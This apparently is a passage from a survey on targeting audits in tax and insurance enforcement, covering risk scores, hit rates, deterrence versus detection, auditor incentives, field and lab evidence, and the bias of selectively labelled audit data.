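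The hit rate also depends on how common violations are, which the ROC curve doesn't show. Suppose there were only 2 violations among the 1,000 reports, and the score was just as good at telling violations from honest reports. The same threshold would flag about 39 honest reports and 1.2 violations on average, so the hit rate would fall from 24 to 3 percent. When violations are rare, a low hit rate is therefore only weak evidence that the score works poorly.

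An auditor without a fixed budget must weigh the two kinds of cost against each other. If he ignores deterrence, an audit is worthwhile when the probability of fraud times the money at stake exceeds the cost of the audit. He moves along the curve until the next group no longer meets this condition.

### A fixed rule that is random for the claimant

Townsend and Mookherjee and Png showed that random audits can do better than fixed ones. Insurers seem to do the opposite, investigating some claims as a matter of course and paying the others directly. Dionne and colleagues argue that this practice is consistent with the earlier results.

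Their insurer does not randomize, so two claims from the same kind of customer with the same red flags get the same treatment. But a claimant doesn't know in advance which flags his claim will raise. Someone planning a fraud cannot tell whether the expert who inspects the car will be suspicious, or whether a claims handler will find a detail in his story odd. To him, investigation is therefore a chance event, with a probability equal to the share of fraudulent claims above the threshold.

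The insurer also doesn't have to publish its list of red flags, because claimants need to know only their overall chance of being investigated if they cheat. Dionne and colleagues show that the rule keeps the same form even if people have only a rough belief about this chance and revise it when they hear what happened to others.

The argument fails if a claimant can predict his own flags perfectly. He would then know for certain whether he was going to be investigated, and could file a false claim only when he was safe. (The same authors show that the threshold rule survives if claimants can suppress some of the flags some of the time.)

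Denmark's tax agency gives its examiners a little more freedom. According to Boserup and Pinje, its computer applies fixed criteria and always flags far more returns than the agency can audit. Examiners then choose which of these to audit based on how serious the flags are, their local knowledge and their resources.

### What the rule was worth to one insurer

Dionne and colleagues applied their rule to car insurance claims for theft and collision at a large European company. They began with 857 files that claims handlers had sent to the investigation unit. They counted 673 of these as fraudulent, whether the fraud was established or only suspected. The other 184 were clean. For comparison, they drew about 1,000 files at random from claims the company had not suspected, and kept the 945 that showed no sign of fraud.

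A regression on these 1,802 files identified 13 red flags. The strongest were a fraud alert from an expert, an alert from an outside organisation, and false documents or duplicate bills. Others included pressure for a quick settlement, changes to the original claim, and a policy that began suspiciously close to the accident. Each flag is either on or off, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible combinations to rank. The paper calculates the likelihood ratios by assuming that the flags are independent among fraudulent claims, and also among honest ones. It reports very small correlations in the data.

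Fraud made up 37 percent of the study's files, so the sample was reweighted to match the company's estimated rate of 8 percent. An average claim cost the company €1,284 and an investigation €280. An investigation therefore pays for itself if the probability of fraud is above 280/1,284, or about 22 percent. Starting from 8 percent, a claim reaches that level when its combination of flags has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, which is the study's calculated threshold.

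| Audit rule | Fraudulent claims audited | Honest claims audited | All claims audited | Hit rate | Yearly cost per policyholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% | €61.60 |
| Any claim with a red flag | 98% | 76% | 78% | 10% | €48.51 |
| All but the nine least suspicious combinations | 94% | 44% | 48% | 16% | €30.75 |
| Best threshold | 67% | 4% | 9.23% | 57.8% | €13.21 |
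| No claims | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | €22.60 |

The second row shows why the insurer needs to rank claims instead of investigating every unusual one. About three-quarters of honest claims have at least one red flag, and investigating all of them would cost more than twice as much as doing nothing.

The company handled about 500,000 claims in the period, worth €642 million, of which about €51 million was fraud. With the best threshold, it would spend about €13 million on investigations and still pay out €17 million on undetected fraud. It would therefore save €21 million, or 41 percent of its fraud losses. If it investigated the same number of claims at random, it would spend the same €13 million to stop less than €5 million of fraud. No amount of random auditing would pay for itself through detection, because the average claim has only an 8 percent chance of being fraudulent.

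The best threshold also varies with the customer, much as cut-offs vary between Scotchmer's classes. Among policyholders without cover for damage to their own car, about 10 percent of claims were fraudulent, and the calculation recommends auditing 15.84 percent of them. For the lowest-risk group, with a fraud rate of 5.83 percent, it recommends 6.44 percent. (The figures for the riskier group cannot all be right. The paper gives a hit rate of 69.52 percent, which would mean catching fraud in 11 percent of claims when only 10 percent are fraudulent.)

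The savings are probably too optimistic, because the data make fraud look easier to recognise than it is. The company's investigators use red flags, so a file with many flags was more likely to be classed as "suspected fraud". The authors also left out 55 of the 1,000 or so files (5.5 percent) in a random sample of unsuspected claims, because these files did contain some indication of fraud. Such cases are the hardest to detect with a score, and the company would not have learned about them by investigating only suspicious claims.

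The baseline may understate the savings because it assumes that people file the same number of false claims however many the company investigates. All of the €21 million therefore comes from detection. If some customers would give up on fraud once two-thirds of false claims led to an investigation, the company would save more. It should then also lower its threshold and investigate some claims on which it expects to lose money from detection alone.

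## Should audits catch the most violations or prevent the most?

An insurer that investigates some claims at a loss to discourage other fraudsters is paying for deterrence. Often the same audits serve both deterrence and detection, as when the auditor in the running example checked the most suspicious reports. The two aims conflict when the people most likely to be violating the rules are not the ones audits are most likely to deter.

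In a simple example, an auditor has 100 audits to use on two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 100 people break the rules no matter what the auditor does. In group B, 60 people break the rules if there are no audits, but all of them stop once the audit rate reaches 10 percent. The auditor knows only which group each person belongs to.

| Audits in A | Audits in B | Violations | Caught | Undetected |
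|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 160 | 10 | 150 |
| 50 | 50 | 160 | 8 | 152 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the auditor wants to catch the most violations, he should audit group A, where an audit has a 10 percent chance of finding one, compared with 6 percent in group B. If he wants as few violations as possible, he should use all 100 audits on group B. This deters 60 people who would otherwise have violated, and the audits catch nobody.

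The uniform rule (middle row) does worst here because a 5 percent audit rate deters nobody in group B. This result depends on all 60 people having the same threshold. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 10 percent, a 5 percent rate would deter half of them, and the uniform rule would leave about 124 undetected violations.

To see the trade-off in general, let V(p) be the number of violations in a group of N people when the audit rate is p. The auditor misses (1 − p)V(p) of them. One more audit raises p by 1/N, which reduces the number he misses by about

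V(p)/N + (1 − p)(−V′(p))/N.

The first term is the group's hit rate. The second is the number of violations that the extra audit prevents and that the auditor would otherwise have missed. An auditor who chooses whom to audit by hit rate alone ignores the second term. With the spread-out thresholds, the first audit in group B catches 0.06 violations on average and prevents 0.6, while an audit in group A catches 0.1 and prevents none.

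This calculation assumes that catching a violation repairs it. That is roughly true of unpaid tax, which the authority can still collect. If the harm is already done by the time of the audit, prevention is worth more than the calculation implies.

Tax authorities usually pursue revenue, which combines the aims of catching and preventing violations. *Audit Probability Versus Effectiveness* (Rablen, 2014) distinguishes the direct revenue that audits bring in from the indirect revenue that people pay because they fear an audit. Rablen notes that the British tax authority is legally required to maximise expected revenue, and that the IRS has traditionally tried to maximise what it collects from the taxpayers it contacts. The IRS target leaves out indirect revenue.

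Even an authority that counts both kinds of revenue does not get the most honest reporting. In Rablen's model, the authority has a fixed budget and must choose between many quick audits and fewer thorough ones. Suppose 40 hours of work uncover 80 percent of what someone has hidden, and 20 hours uncover 50 percent. With 4,000 hours, the authority can do 100 thorough audits or 200 quick ones. If people hide the same amount either way, the quick audits find 25 percent more. But people respond to how much an audit would find, so too many quick audits make them less honest. At the number of audits that maximises honest reporting, a few more would barely change what people declare and would still raise direct revenue. The authority therefore does more audits than that, even though the extra ones reduce the income people declare.

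### Audits that lose money

Dionne and colleagues, in their car insurance calibration, find that an investigation breaks even when the chance of fraud is about 22 percent. They prove that the best threshold for investigating is below the break-even point if suspicion rises in small enough steps from one claim to the next.

Suppose the insurer investigates another 100 claims of a kind that is fraudulent 15 percent of the time. It spends €28,000 and avoids €19,260 in payouts, so it loses €8,740. At the calibrated detection rate of 67 percent, each false claim costs the insurer about €611 on average, counting payouts on the fraud it misses and investigations of the fraud it catches. The 100 audits therefore pay for themselves if the higher risk of detection deters 15 people from filing a false claim.

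The investigation unit's accounts don't include any of this saving. A manager who had to show a profit would drop these audits, so Dionne and colleagues conclude that the insurer should not run the unit as a profit centre. They also find that the insurer should aim for a higher detection rate among customers who commit more fraud or whose fraud falls by a larger percentage when detection rises.

Nobody knows how strongly fraud responds to audits, so the calibration shows how to rank claims but not how many loss-making audits the company should accept.

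### The temptation to stop

Auditing group B catches nobody, so after a few years somebody in charge of the budget will ask what the 100 audits are for. If that person cancels them, 60 people will start violating again.

The problem can arise before the first audit. In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) point out that once the returns are in, an authority no longer has a reason to carry out the audits it announced. Taxpayers foresee this and ignore the announcement, which the paper calls an empty threat. In its model, taxpayers file first, and the authority then decides how many low returns to audit, aiming to maximise revenue after audit costs.

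In the earlier example, 500 people owe 20, another 500 owe nothing, and the fine is 20. Suppose each audit costs 8. If everyone is honest, auditing the "I owe nothing" returns recovers nothing, so the authority stops. Then all 500 people who owe tax evade it. Half of the "I owe nothing" returns are now false and an audit recovers 20 on average, so the authority wants to audit all of them. But if it does, nobody dares to lie.

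The equilibrium lies between these extremes. An audit of a false return recovers g + F, the tax plus the fine, which is 40. The authority is indifferent about auditing when the share of false returns is

c/(g + F),

where c is the cost of an audit. Here that share is 8/40, or 20 percent, which means 125 false returns alongside the 500 true ones. Taxpayers are indifferent about evading at the usual deterrence threshold, g/(g + F), or 50 percent.

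| | With commitment | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|
| People who evade | 0 | 125 |
| Chance of audit on an "I owe nothing" return | just over 50% | 50% |
| Audits | about 250 | 312.5 |
| Hit rate | 0% | 20% |
| Revenue after audit costs | about 8,000 | 7,500 |

The chance of an audit is practically the same in both columns. Without commitment, the authority audits more and catches more people but ends up with less money. Some people must evade in that case, because otherwise the authority would have no reason to audit.

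Higher fines reduce evasion in this model, but no finite fine can eliminate it. Tripling the fine to 60 cuts the number of evaders from 125 to about 56, and the number of audits from about 312 to 139.

Total evasion can stay the same even if some people are always honest. Suppose only 250 of the 500 people who owe tax would ever consider evading it. Each of them now evades with a probability of 50 percent instead of 25, and there are still 125 evaders, because audits break even at that number. Total evasion falls only when fewer than 125 people are willing to cheat. The authority then audits no one, and everyone willing to cheat does so.

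The authority in this model can buy as many audits as it likes. *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) caps the number. With a cap below 250 audits in the example, everybody who owes tax evades and the authority uses its whole budget. With a cap above 500, the outcome is the one in the right-hand column. Between 250 and 500, universal evasion is always one possible outcome, and there may be others.

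Their 1984 paper also covers an authority that cares about honesty as well as revenue. If its budget is large enough, the authority can make everyone comply by auditing very slightly more often than in the equilibrium. The extra audits cost little, but the authority loses its income from fines and has to keep paying for audits that find nothing.

Like the basic deterrence model, these models exaggerate how much people cheat. The IRS audited about 2 percent of returns at the time, but the 1984 paper calculates that even with a fine of three times the evaded tax, the agency would have needed the capacity to audit more than 25 percent to get any compliance at all. So the comparison between the two columns is more useful than the level of evasion in either.

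### Paying auditors by the catch

Any one of a tax authority's many auditors has almost no effect on how honest taxpayers are. *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing* (Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet, 2012) shows that this makes the cut-off rule hard to implement. The rule sends auditors only to honest people, so an auditor whose pay depends on the evasion he uncovers will instead audit the richer people who report exactly the cut-off. But without any reward for results, he has no reason to do the work.

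Dionne and colleagues found a similar problem with a flat bonus for each fraudster an investigator catches. Investigators would concentrate on the types of customer with the highest hit rates and neglect the rest, even though the best audit rule requires different hit rates for different types. The insurer can correct this by paying a larger bonus where success is rarer. If investigators succeed 60 percent of the time with one type of customer and 30 percent with another, bonuses of €50 and €100 make an audit of either type worth €30 to them on average.

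With a flat bonus, auditors move to the group with the higher hit rate until the rates are equal. Suppose that in the two-group example only 40 people in group A violate, whatever the audit rate, and there are 150 audits. If auditors check less than 10 percent of group B, all 60 potential violators there violate, and more auditors move to B. If they check more than 10 percent, nobody in B violates, and auditors leave. They settle on 100 audits in B and 50 in A. Auditors stay in B only if its hit rate matches the 4 percent in A, so 40 people in B must violate.

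The auditors then catch 6 violators and miss 74. If the authority could hold the audit rate in group B just above 10 percent, nobody in B would violate. The auditors would catch about 2 violators and miss about 38, with the same 150 audits.

Nicola Persico showed in 2002 that police officers who each maximise successful searches do not necessarily minimise crime. Di Porto and colleagues cite this result and a similar one by Joseph Harrington about competition authorities that try to convict as many cartels as possible.

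Persico's article was about racial profiling, where the choice between hit rates and deterrence also affects fairness. When both groups in the last example have a 4 percent hit rate, an honest person in group B is audited twice as often as an honest person in group A. Equal hit rates still look fair, because they suggest that officers search each group only as much as the evidence justifies.

Giving both groups the same audit rate is a different standard, and it can raise or lower the number of violations. In the original example with 100 audits, auditors paid for each violation they catch would audit only group A and leave 150 violations undetected. The uniform rule leaves about 124 if the thresholds in group B are spread out, and 152 if everyone's threshold is 10 percent. The effect of equal rates therefore depends on how people in each group respond to audits, which hit rates alone don't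 show.

An alternative is to pay auditors a share of the tax they recover. Di Porto and colleagues give an example in which half of the firms are honest and auditors can check 10 percent of all firms. In this example, a fixed reward per catch raises about 3 percent more total revenue than paying a share, because paying a share draws auditors toward large firms and away from the low reports that a cut-off rule would target.

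### The Italian labour inspectors

Di Porto and colleagues also estimated what a real agency loses in this way. They used records of inspections from 2000 to 2005 by INPS, the Italian social security institute, which checks whether firms have paid the labour taxes on their employees, about 40 percent of gross pay. The study kept 176,230 inspections that INPS had started on its own initiative, using documents about the firm.

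To find out what the inspectors were trying to maximise, the study looked for an outcome that was equal across the kinds of firm they inspected. Among firms that reported up to 10 employees, 40 percent of inspections found underpaid tax. Industry and firm size together explained only about 1 percent of the variation in whether inspections succeeded, but the amount of evasion rose with firm size. This is what one would expect if inspectors were maximising the number of catches and ignoring how much each was worth.

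The evidence is weaker for larger firms. Inspections of these firms succeeded 54 percent of the time, so inspectors who wanted to catch more violations should have inspected more of them and fewer small firms. Larger firms may take longer to inspect, but the study found no clear sign of this.

Di Porto and colleagues then fitted a model of firms and inspectors to the data and calculated what INPS could collect if it committed to a cut-off rule with the same number of audits. Revenue from firms willing to cheat would rise by about 11 percent in the smallest size class and by 3 to 4 percent in the two classes of larger firms. Many firms are honest anyway, so total revenue would rise by less, about 4 percent for the smallest class and 2 percent for the others. The paper's introduction gives the gain in total revenue as around 5 percent.

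The loss is small mainly because the model finds little evasion to begin with. It estimates that INPS already collects 94 percent of what the smallest firms owe. This estimate may be too high. The average small firm caught cheating owed €17,683, which the study converts to 0.67 undeclared workers by dividing by an average salary of €26,500. But the firm owes labour tax, which is only about 40 percent of salary, so the same sum would correspond to about 1.7 workers for a year. (Some inspections cover more than one year, which would bring the number down again.)

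The model also doesn't easily explain why firms are so honest. INPS inspects only about 2 percent of small firms a year, and the fine is a third of the unpaid tax. The model fits the data only if firms behave as if being caught cost them more than six times the amount they had underreported. The study shows that an agency can lose little by letting auditors try to catch the most violations when most firms pay anyway. It is much weaker evidence about places where evasion is common or firms respond strongly to audits.

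### When a hit rate misleads

A rising hit rate can mean that enforcement is getting worse. In the equilibrium without commitment, the hit rate is c/(g + F), so it rises with the cost of an audit, c. If that cost rises from 8 to 10, the hit rate goes up from 20 to 25 percent, the number of evaders rises from 125 to about 167, and the authority carries out about 333 audits instead of 312. A report that gave only the number of audits and the hit rate would show both increasing but leave out the rise in evasion.

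A high average can also hide audits that the auditor should have done but didn't. In the running example, auditing the ten most suspicious reports gives a hit rate of 60 percent. Auditing the next 40 as well would catch twice as many violations but lower the overall rate to 24 percent, so an auditor whose job depended on his hit rate would stop after ten.

A hit rate of zero is the hardest to interpret. It can mean that deterrence works perfectly, as in group B, or that the violations are outside the audited group, as under the cut-off rule. Auditors can distinguish the two only by auditing a random sample of the whole population.

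Hit rates are a good guide when audits don't change behaviour, as in group A. The auditor can then only catch violations, not prevent them, so he should put each additional audit where it is most likely to find one. He should compare the hit rates of the last few audits in each group rather than the averages, which include easy cases he would have checked anyway.

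## Does targeting beat random selection in the field?

In field studies, targeting generally beats random selection. With the same number of audits, a well-informed auditor finds or prevents about two to three times as much as one who picks at random. It is less clear that targeting also improves later behaviour more, because people who break the rules on purpose may respond least to an audit.

### How much more does targeting find?

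Brazil's federal government used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for corruption. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025) trained a model to predict from a municipality's budget whether auditors would find corruption there. In their simulations, auditing the municipalities with the highest predicted risk finds almost twice as many corrupt ones as the lottery does with the same number of audits. The simulations assume that budgets stay the same, but mayors who knew about the model might change theirs to avoid an audit.

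How much targeting can improve on random selection depends on how common violations are, because a hit rate can't go above 100 percent. In the running example, where only 2 percent of reports contain violations, the score caught twelve times as many as the uniform rule. If a fifth of reports contained violations, even a perfect score could find at most five times as many as a random draw. Doubling the catch may therefore be a better result than it looks next to the running example.

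Norway comes close to that case. Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, studied about 310,000 taxpayers who had claimed large deductions on their 2013 returns. The tax administration audited a random 15,000 of them and corrected the deductions of about 20 percent. It then used the results to build a risk score between 0 and 1. Auditors had corrected only 5 percent of the people who scored below 0.25, but more than 40 percent of those above 0.75. An authority that audited only the top scorers would therefore find about twice as many false deductions as one that drew names by lot from the same group. (The same audits trained the score, so these figures may flatter it. The score also ranks people better than it measures their risk, since well under three-quarters of the top group needed correcting.)

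Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested inspectors' judgement instead of a formula. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally decides for itself which plants to inspect. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, the regulator promised each plant in the treatment group an inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three inspections a year. The extra inspections were allocated at random.

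The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance improved only slightly. An earlier version of the study (2014), which used data on 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, helps explain why. It found that the costs of regulation fall mostly on extreme polluters. Random inspections reached these plants less often, so the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group.

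When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on those it expects to pollute most. Duflo and colleagues estimate that half of all plants receive fewer than one inspection a year, while the worst may receive ten. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigns reduce pollution by three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator has poor information about what plants emit. The factor of three depends on their model, because the experiment added random inspections to the regulator's usual ones rather than replacing them. The experiment mainly shows that extra random inspections achieve little when inspectors already visit the worst plants.

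Workplace inspections in the United States allow a more direct test, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assigned some of them at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent. Using machine learning, they estimated that OSHA could have prevented about twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most, and that choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. The most dangerous workplaces were therefore mostly also the ones that inspections improved, unlike group A in the earlier two-group example, where audits deterred nobody.

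### What people do after an audit

Auditors tend to pick people who have had an unusual year, and their next year is usually more normal whether or not they are audited. In the Norwegian group, people who were not randomly selected for audit claimed about 49,000 kroner in deductions for 2013, 36,000 for 2014, and 30,000 for 2015. A researcher who followed only audited taxpayers might have attributed this entire drop of almost 20,000 kroner to the audits.

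Løyland and colleagues isolated the effect of the audits by comparing audited and unaudited people. The audits reduced deductions by a little over 2,000 kroner in each of the first two years and a little over 1,000 in each of the next two, for a total of about 6,700 kroner over four years.

The random audits also removed some false deductions immediately. Corrections averaged about 8,300 kroner per person in the audited group and 3,700 in the comparison group, where the tax administration made its usual checks. The difference, about 4,500 kroner, is smaller than the amount people later stopped claiming. At the Norwegian tax rate of 23 percent, the extra corrections bring in about 1,040 kroner per audit and the later change in behaviour about 1,540. Each audit costs about 1,330 kroner, so a random audit of this group pays for itself only if the tax administration counts the change in behaviour.

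The later effect rises with the risk score. It is close to zero among people who scored below 0.25 and reaches almost 18,000 kroner over four years among those above 0.75. But the administration conducted these audits by correspondence and contacted people only when it found a problem, so most taxpayers with correct returns never knew they were audited. For each krone that auditors corrected, people in the top two of four risk groups reduced their later deductions by about two kroner. This ratio doesn't differ significantly across the risk groups. The main reason high scorers responded more is that auditors had more to correct.

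The administration also ran an ordinary targeted audit, which covered the 2014 returns of all 6,500 taxpayers whose score was above a threshold. People just above and just below the threshold had nearly identical scores, so any sudden difference in their later returns must come from the audit. Those just above it claimed about 10,900 kroner less in the first year, 6,800 less in the second and 3,700 less in the third, although the last figure is not statistically significant. The total of about 21,000 kroner is close to the estimate for top scorers in the random audit.

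Løyland and colleagues calculate that auditing pays for itself at any score above about 0.2, but the administration's threshold was above 0.75. Counting later behaviour is therefore a reason to audit lower-scoring cases, as it was for the car insurer. The calculation leaves out what taxpayers lose, and some of these taxpayers were probably just confused by the rules.

American results are less uniform. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) studied about 380,000 self-employed people who filed returns for 2014. More than 3,000 of them were audited face to face and almost 14,000 by mail. It compared both groups with unaudited people who were similar to them on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's own risk score. It also separated audits that began before the person filed the next year's return from those that began afterward.

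| Type of audit | Began before the next return | Began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | 42% more tax reported ($2,500) | 21% more ($1,600) |
| By mail | 3% less in the first year ($71), 6% less in the second ($127) | 26% more ($1,294) |

Face-to-face audits consistently led people to report more tax. Mail audits that started early led people to report less, and about half of mail audits start early. Beer and colleagues could not explain this drop by the kinds of tax issue that early audits cover, and they suspect a psychological cause. Laboratory experiments have found a "bomb-crater effect", where people cheat more after an audit because they think another one is unlikely to follow so soon. Many people also don't recognise a mail audit as an audit, and 40 percent never reply to the notices.

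Mail audits are still attractive because they cost $564 on average, compared with $6,418 for a face-to-face audit. A late mail audit brings in more than twice the $564 average through the next year's return alone.

The IRS did not choose these audits at random. If examiners chose people because of something missing from the data, the matched comparison could be wrong, although returns from 2010 to 2013 gave similar results. Without a randomly audited group, the study shows how targeted audits affect later behaviour but not whether random audits would have had a larger effect. *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2024) found that Finnish firms reported higher profits immediately after a risk-based audit and continued to do so, but it also has no randomly audited group for comparison.

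### Mistakes and deliberate evasion

A taxpayer can have a high risk score because he is confused or because he is cheating. Christiansen (2024), in *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, could distinguish confusion from cheating because Danish auditors recorded their impression of each taxpayer's willingness to follow the rules. The data cover more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed people between 2006 and 2017. Christiansen measured how people responded to audits by comparing those already audited with those whose audit was still to come, a method described in the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Tax Audits*.

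People who had made honest mistakes complied better after the audit. Over five years, this brought in extra revenue of more than three times the tax the audit had uncovered. Deliberate evaders didn't change their behaviour, and the authority recovered little of what they owed. The working-paper version, *Efficient Targeting of Tax Audits*, notes that ordinary audits typically target these evaders.

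These results affect what a risk score should predict. Suppose one taxpayer has underpaid 1,000 by mistake and another has hidden 3,000 on purpose. A score that predicts unpaid tax ranks the second person higher. But an audit of the first brings in 1,000 now and more than 3,000 later, while an audit of the second brings in at most 3,000. The authority should audit the first person if it wants revenue, although it might still prefer to audit the second for fairness, or because letting open cheats go would encourage others.

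The Danish and Norwegian results are compatible. In Norway, the score covered wage earners' deductions, where misunderstandings are probably common, and the study couldn't separate confusion from evasion. Christiansen's categories depend on auditors' impressions, and a skilled evader may well pass for a confused taxpayer. If some did, honest people's true response would be even larger than he found.

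A cheat could also learn from an audit that the authority can't see what he is hiding. In *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020) call this an "approval effect" and look for it in several years of random audits in Norway. Their results suggest that compliance improved after audits.

### People who only expect an audit

The studies of later behaviour compare audited people with unaudited people. But the prospect of an audit can also change the behaviour of people who are never audited.

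A Danish experiment tested this directly. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with the tax agency, which thoroughly audited half of a sample of over 40,000 people and did not audit the rest. The next year, the agency sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, warning of either a possible or a certain audit. Boserup and Pinje used data from this experiment to study audit classes.

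People who had been audited reported substantially more of the kind of income that only they could report. The letters also increased reporting, especially when they threatened a higher probability of audit. This supports the basic deterrence model. But both the audits and the letters were assigned at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether a targeted rule would have deterred more people.

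Researchers have had to compare countries to get evidence on audit rules themselves. Eberhartinger, Safaei and colleagues (2021) found that companies avoid less tax in countries whose tax authorities choose audits by risk, and that those authorities spend less on enforcement. These authorities may also be better run in other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Random and cut-off rules in the laboratory

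A laboratory experiment can change the audit rule while holding everything else constant. In *Who is audited?*, Kamijo, Masuda and Uemura (2017) recruited 140 students at a Japanese university and put them in groups of four that changed every round. In each of 20 rounds, students received a random income between 0 and 1,000 yen and paid 20 percent tax on the income they declared. Audited students paid 60 percent of any income they had hidden, so the deterrence threshold was one third.

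The experiment compared four audit rules, all designed to produce one audit per group on average if everyone behaved as theory predicts.

| Audit rule | Predicted behaviour | Average share of income declared |
|---|---|---|
| Random: one person in four | Everyone declares nothing | 51% |
| Cut-off at 750: lower reports audited with a chance of 1/3 | Honest up to 750, then declare 750 | 59% |
| Cut-off at 500: lower reports audited with a chance of 1/2 | Honest up to 500, then declare 500 | 64% |
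| Lowest report in the group audited | Honest up to about 306, then partly honest | 66% |

All three report-contingent rules did better than the random rule, but by much less than theory predicts. The random rule did far better than expected, and the cut-off at 750, which should have been the best, came third. Under that cut-off, only 37 percent of reports from students who had earned up to 750 were completely honest. The audit probability was exactly at the threshold, so these students expected to lose nothing by lying. Auditing with a probability slightly above the threshold, as Das and colleagues advise, would address this. The cut-off at 500 left a wider margin, and 52 percent of reports from students below it were honest.

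The three report-contingent rules do not differ significantly in a simple comparison. After controlling for attitudes to tax and other characteristics, auditing the lowest report beats the 750 cut-off by about 8.5 percentage points.

The comparison also slightly favours the cut-off rules because they audit more people when more people lie, while a random rule always audits one person per group. With a cut-off at 500, the average could rise to two audits per group if everyone reported less than 500. The Brno experiment avoided this problem by keeping the average audit rate the same, and its results were in the same direction.

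### Why targeted audits give biased data

An auditor can only learn from the reports he checks. If he chooses them by a score and then uses the results to improve the score, the new score has the same gaps as the old one. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because only the selected cases are labeled "honest" or "violation".

In the running example, the auditor finds 12 of the 20 violations, and the other 8 are among the 950 reports he never opens. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears that the score doesn't detect, and violations in the low group rise from 4 to 40. The auditor still finds 12, and his hit rate is still 24 percent. A score trained on his results would rate low-scoring reports as safe, however many violations they contained.

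Targeted audits can also overstate the size of a typical violation. In Norway, the usual checks selected returns with suspicious entries, and the corrections they produced in the comparison group averaged about 55,700 kroner. Corrections in the randomly audited group averaged 37,900 kroner. Anyone who relied on the suspicious cases alone would overestimate the typical false deduction by almost half.

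Doing more targeted audits doesn't solve the problem. An auditor can correct for unequal selection only if every report had some chance of being chosen and he knows that chance. If he audits a report with probability p and finds a violation, he counts it as 1/p violations. Each violation then adds p × 1/p = 1 to his estimate on average, whatever the report's score. A threshold rule sets p to zero for most reports, and weighting the others can't make up for the missing results.

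Suppose the auditor in the running example moves 10 of his 50 audits to reports he would otherwise have ignored, and chooses at random within each group.

| Score | Reports | Audits | Violations found, on average | Each one counts as | Estimated violations, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| High | 40 | 30 | 4.5 | 1.33 | 6 |
| Medium and low | 950 | 10 | 0.08 | 95 | 8 |
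| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 10.6 | | 20 |

The estimate is right on average, and the auditor finds only 1.4 fewer violations as a result of doing the random audits it requires. But with so few audits, the estimate is too noisy to rely on in any single year. In eleven years out of twelve, the ten random audits find nothing, and he estimates that there are about 12 violations. In the other year they find one, and his estimate is about 107.

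A larger authority gets a much more useful estimate from the same split. With 100,000 reports and 5,000 audits, it would make 1,000 random checks in the bottom group and find about eight violations there. It would estimate the total of 2,000 violations with a standard error of about 275.

### Random audits as training data

Tax authorities use random audits to build their scores for this reason. In the Norwegian study, the tax administration first audited people regardless of how suspicious they looked, then trained a model to predict the audit results from about 50 characteristics, such as their current and past returns. Since 2015 it has used the model to score taxpayers and has audited as many of the highest scorers as its budget allows.

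The IRS has also long used its random research audits, now called the National Research Program, to both train and test its scores. It can apply a new score to randomly audited returns held out of the training data, then check whether the returns with high scores contained the most errors. It can't run this test on targeted audits alone, because it would never learn which errors the old score had missed.

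Random audits are expensive, and their results become outdated as the tax code and methods of cheating change. Ordinary audits provide more recent and far more plentiful results. A May 2025 report by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, cited in *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (Shaikh, 2025), suggested that the IRS could use these results in its AI models for choosing audits. This would help keep the models current, but it would also bring back the selective-labels problem unless the IRS knew each return's chance of selection and corrected for it.

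The IRS wants to find as much unpaid tax as it can each year, and also to estimate how much there is in the whole population. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS on a way to do both with one set of audits.

Their method sorts returns into groups by how much unpaid tax a model predicts. It audits the groups with high predictions more often, but gives returns in the other groups a known chance of selection. The authority can then weight the results as in the table above, and retrain the model each year on returns from the whole population. On real IRS data, the method recovered about as much unpaid tax as methods that aimed mainly at revenue, and it still gave an unbiased estimate of the total. The test used past audits, so it couldn't show whether taxpayers would have filed differently under the new rule.

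## What is the best rule when the audited party can shape the signal?

People who know what looks suspicious can often avoid it. A fraudulent claimant who has heard that insurers distrust people in a hurry to be paid can wait for his money, and a thief can take amounts small enough to pass for errors. *Signal shaping* is anything the audited party does, or is trained into doing, that makes a violation look less suspicious. The results for ranked audits so far mostly assume that there is no signal shaping.

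In the running example, an auditor checks the 50 highest-scoring reports out of 1,000 and finds 12 of the 20 violations. Suppose the violators learn to copy honest reports, so that their scores have the same distribution as everyone else's. Violations then make up 2 percent of the reports at every score, and the auditor finds one violation on average in 50 audits, as many as under the uniform rule.

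The result is even worse if violators always avoid high and very high scores. The 38 honest reports with those scores still use up 38 audits, leaving 12 for the other 962 reports, which now contain all 20 violations. If the auditor spreads these 12 audits evenly, he finds 12 × 20/962, or about 0.25 violations, a quarter of what he would find by drawing lots. Each violator has a 1.25 percent chance of an audit, and a violation is worth 0.94 to him, compared with 0.75 under the uniform rule.

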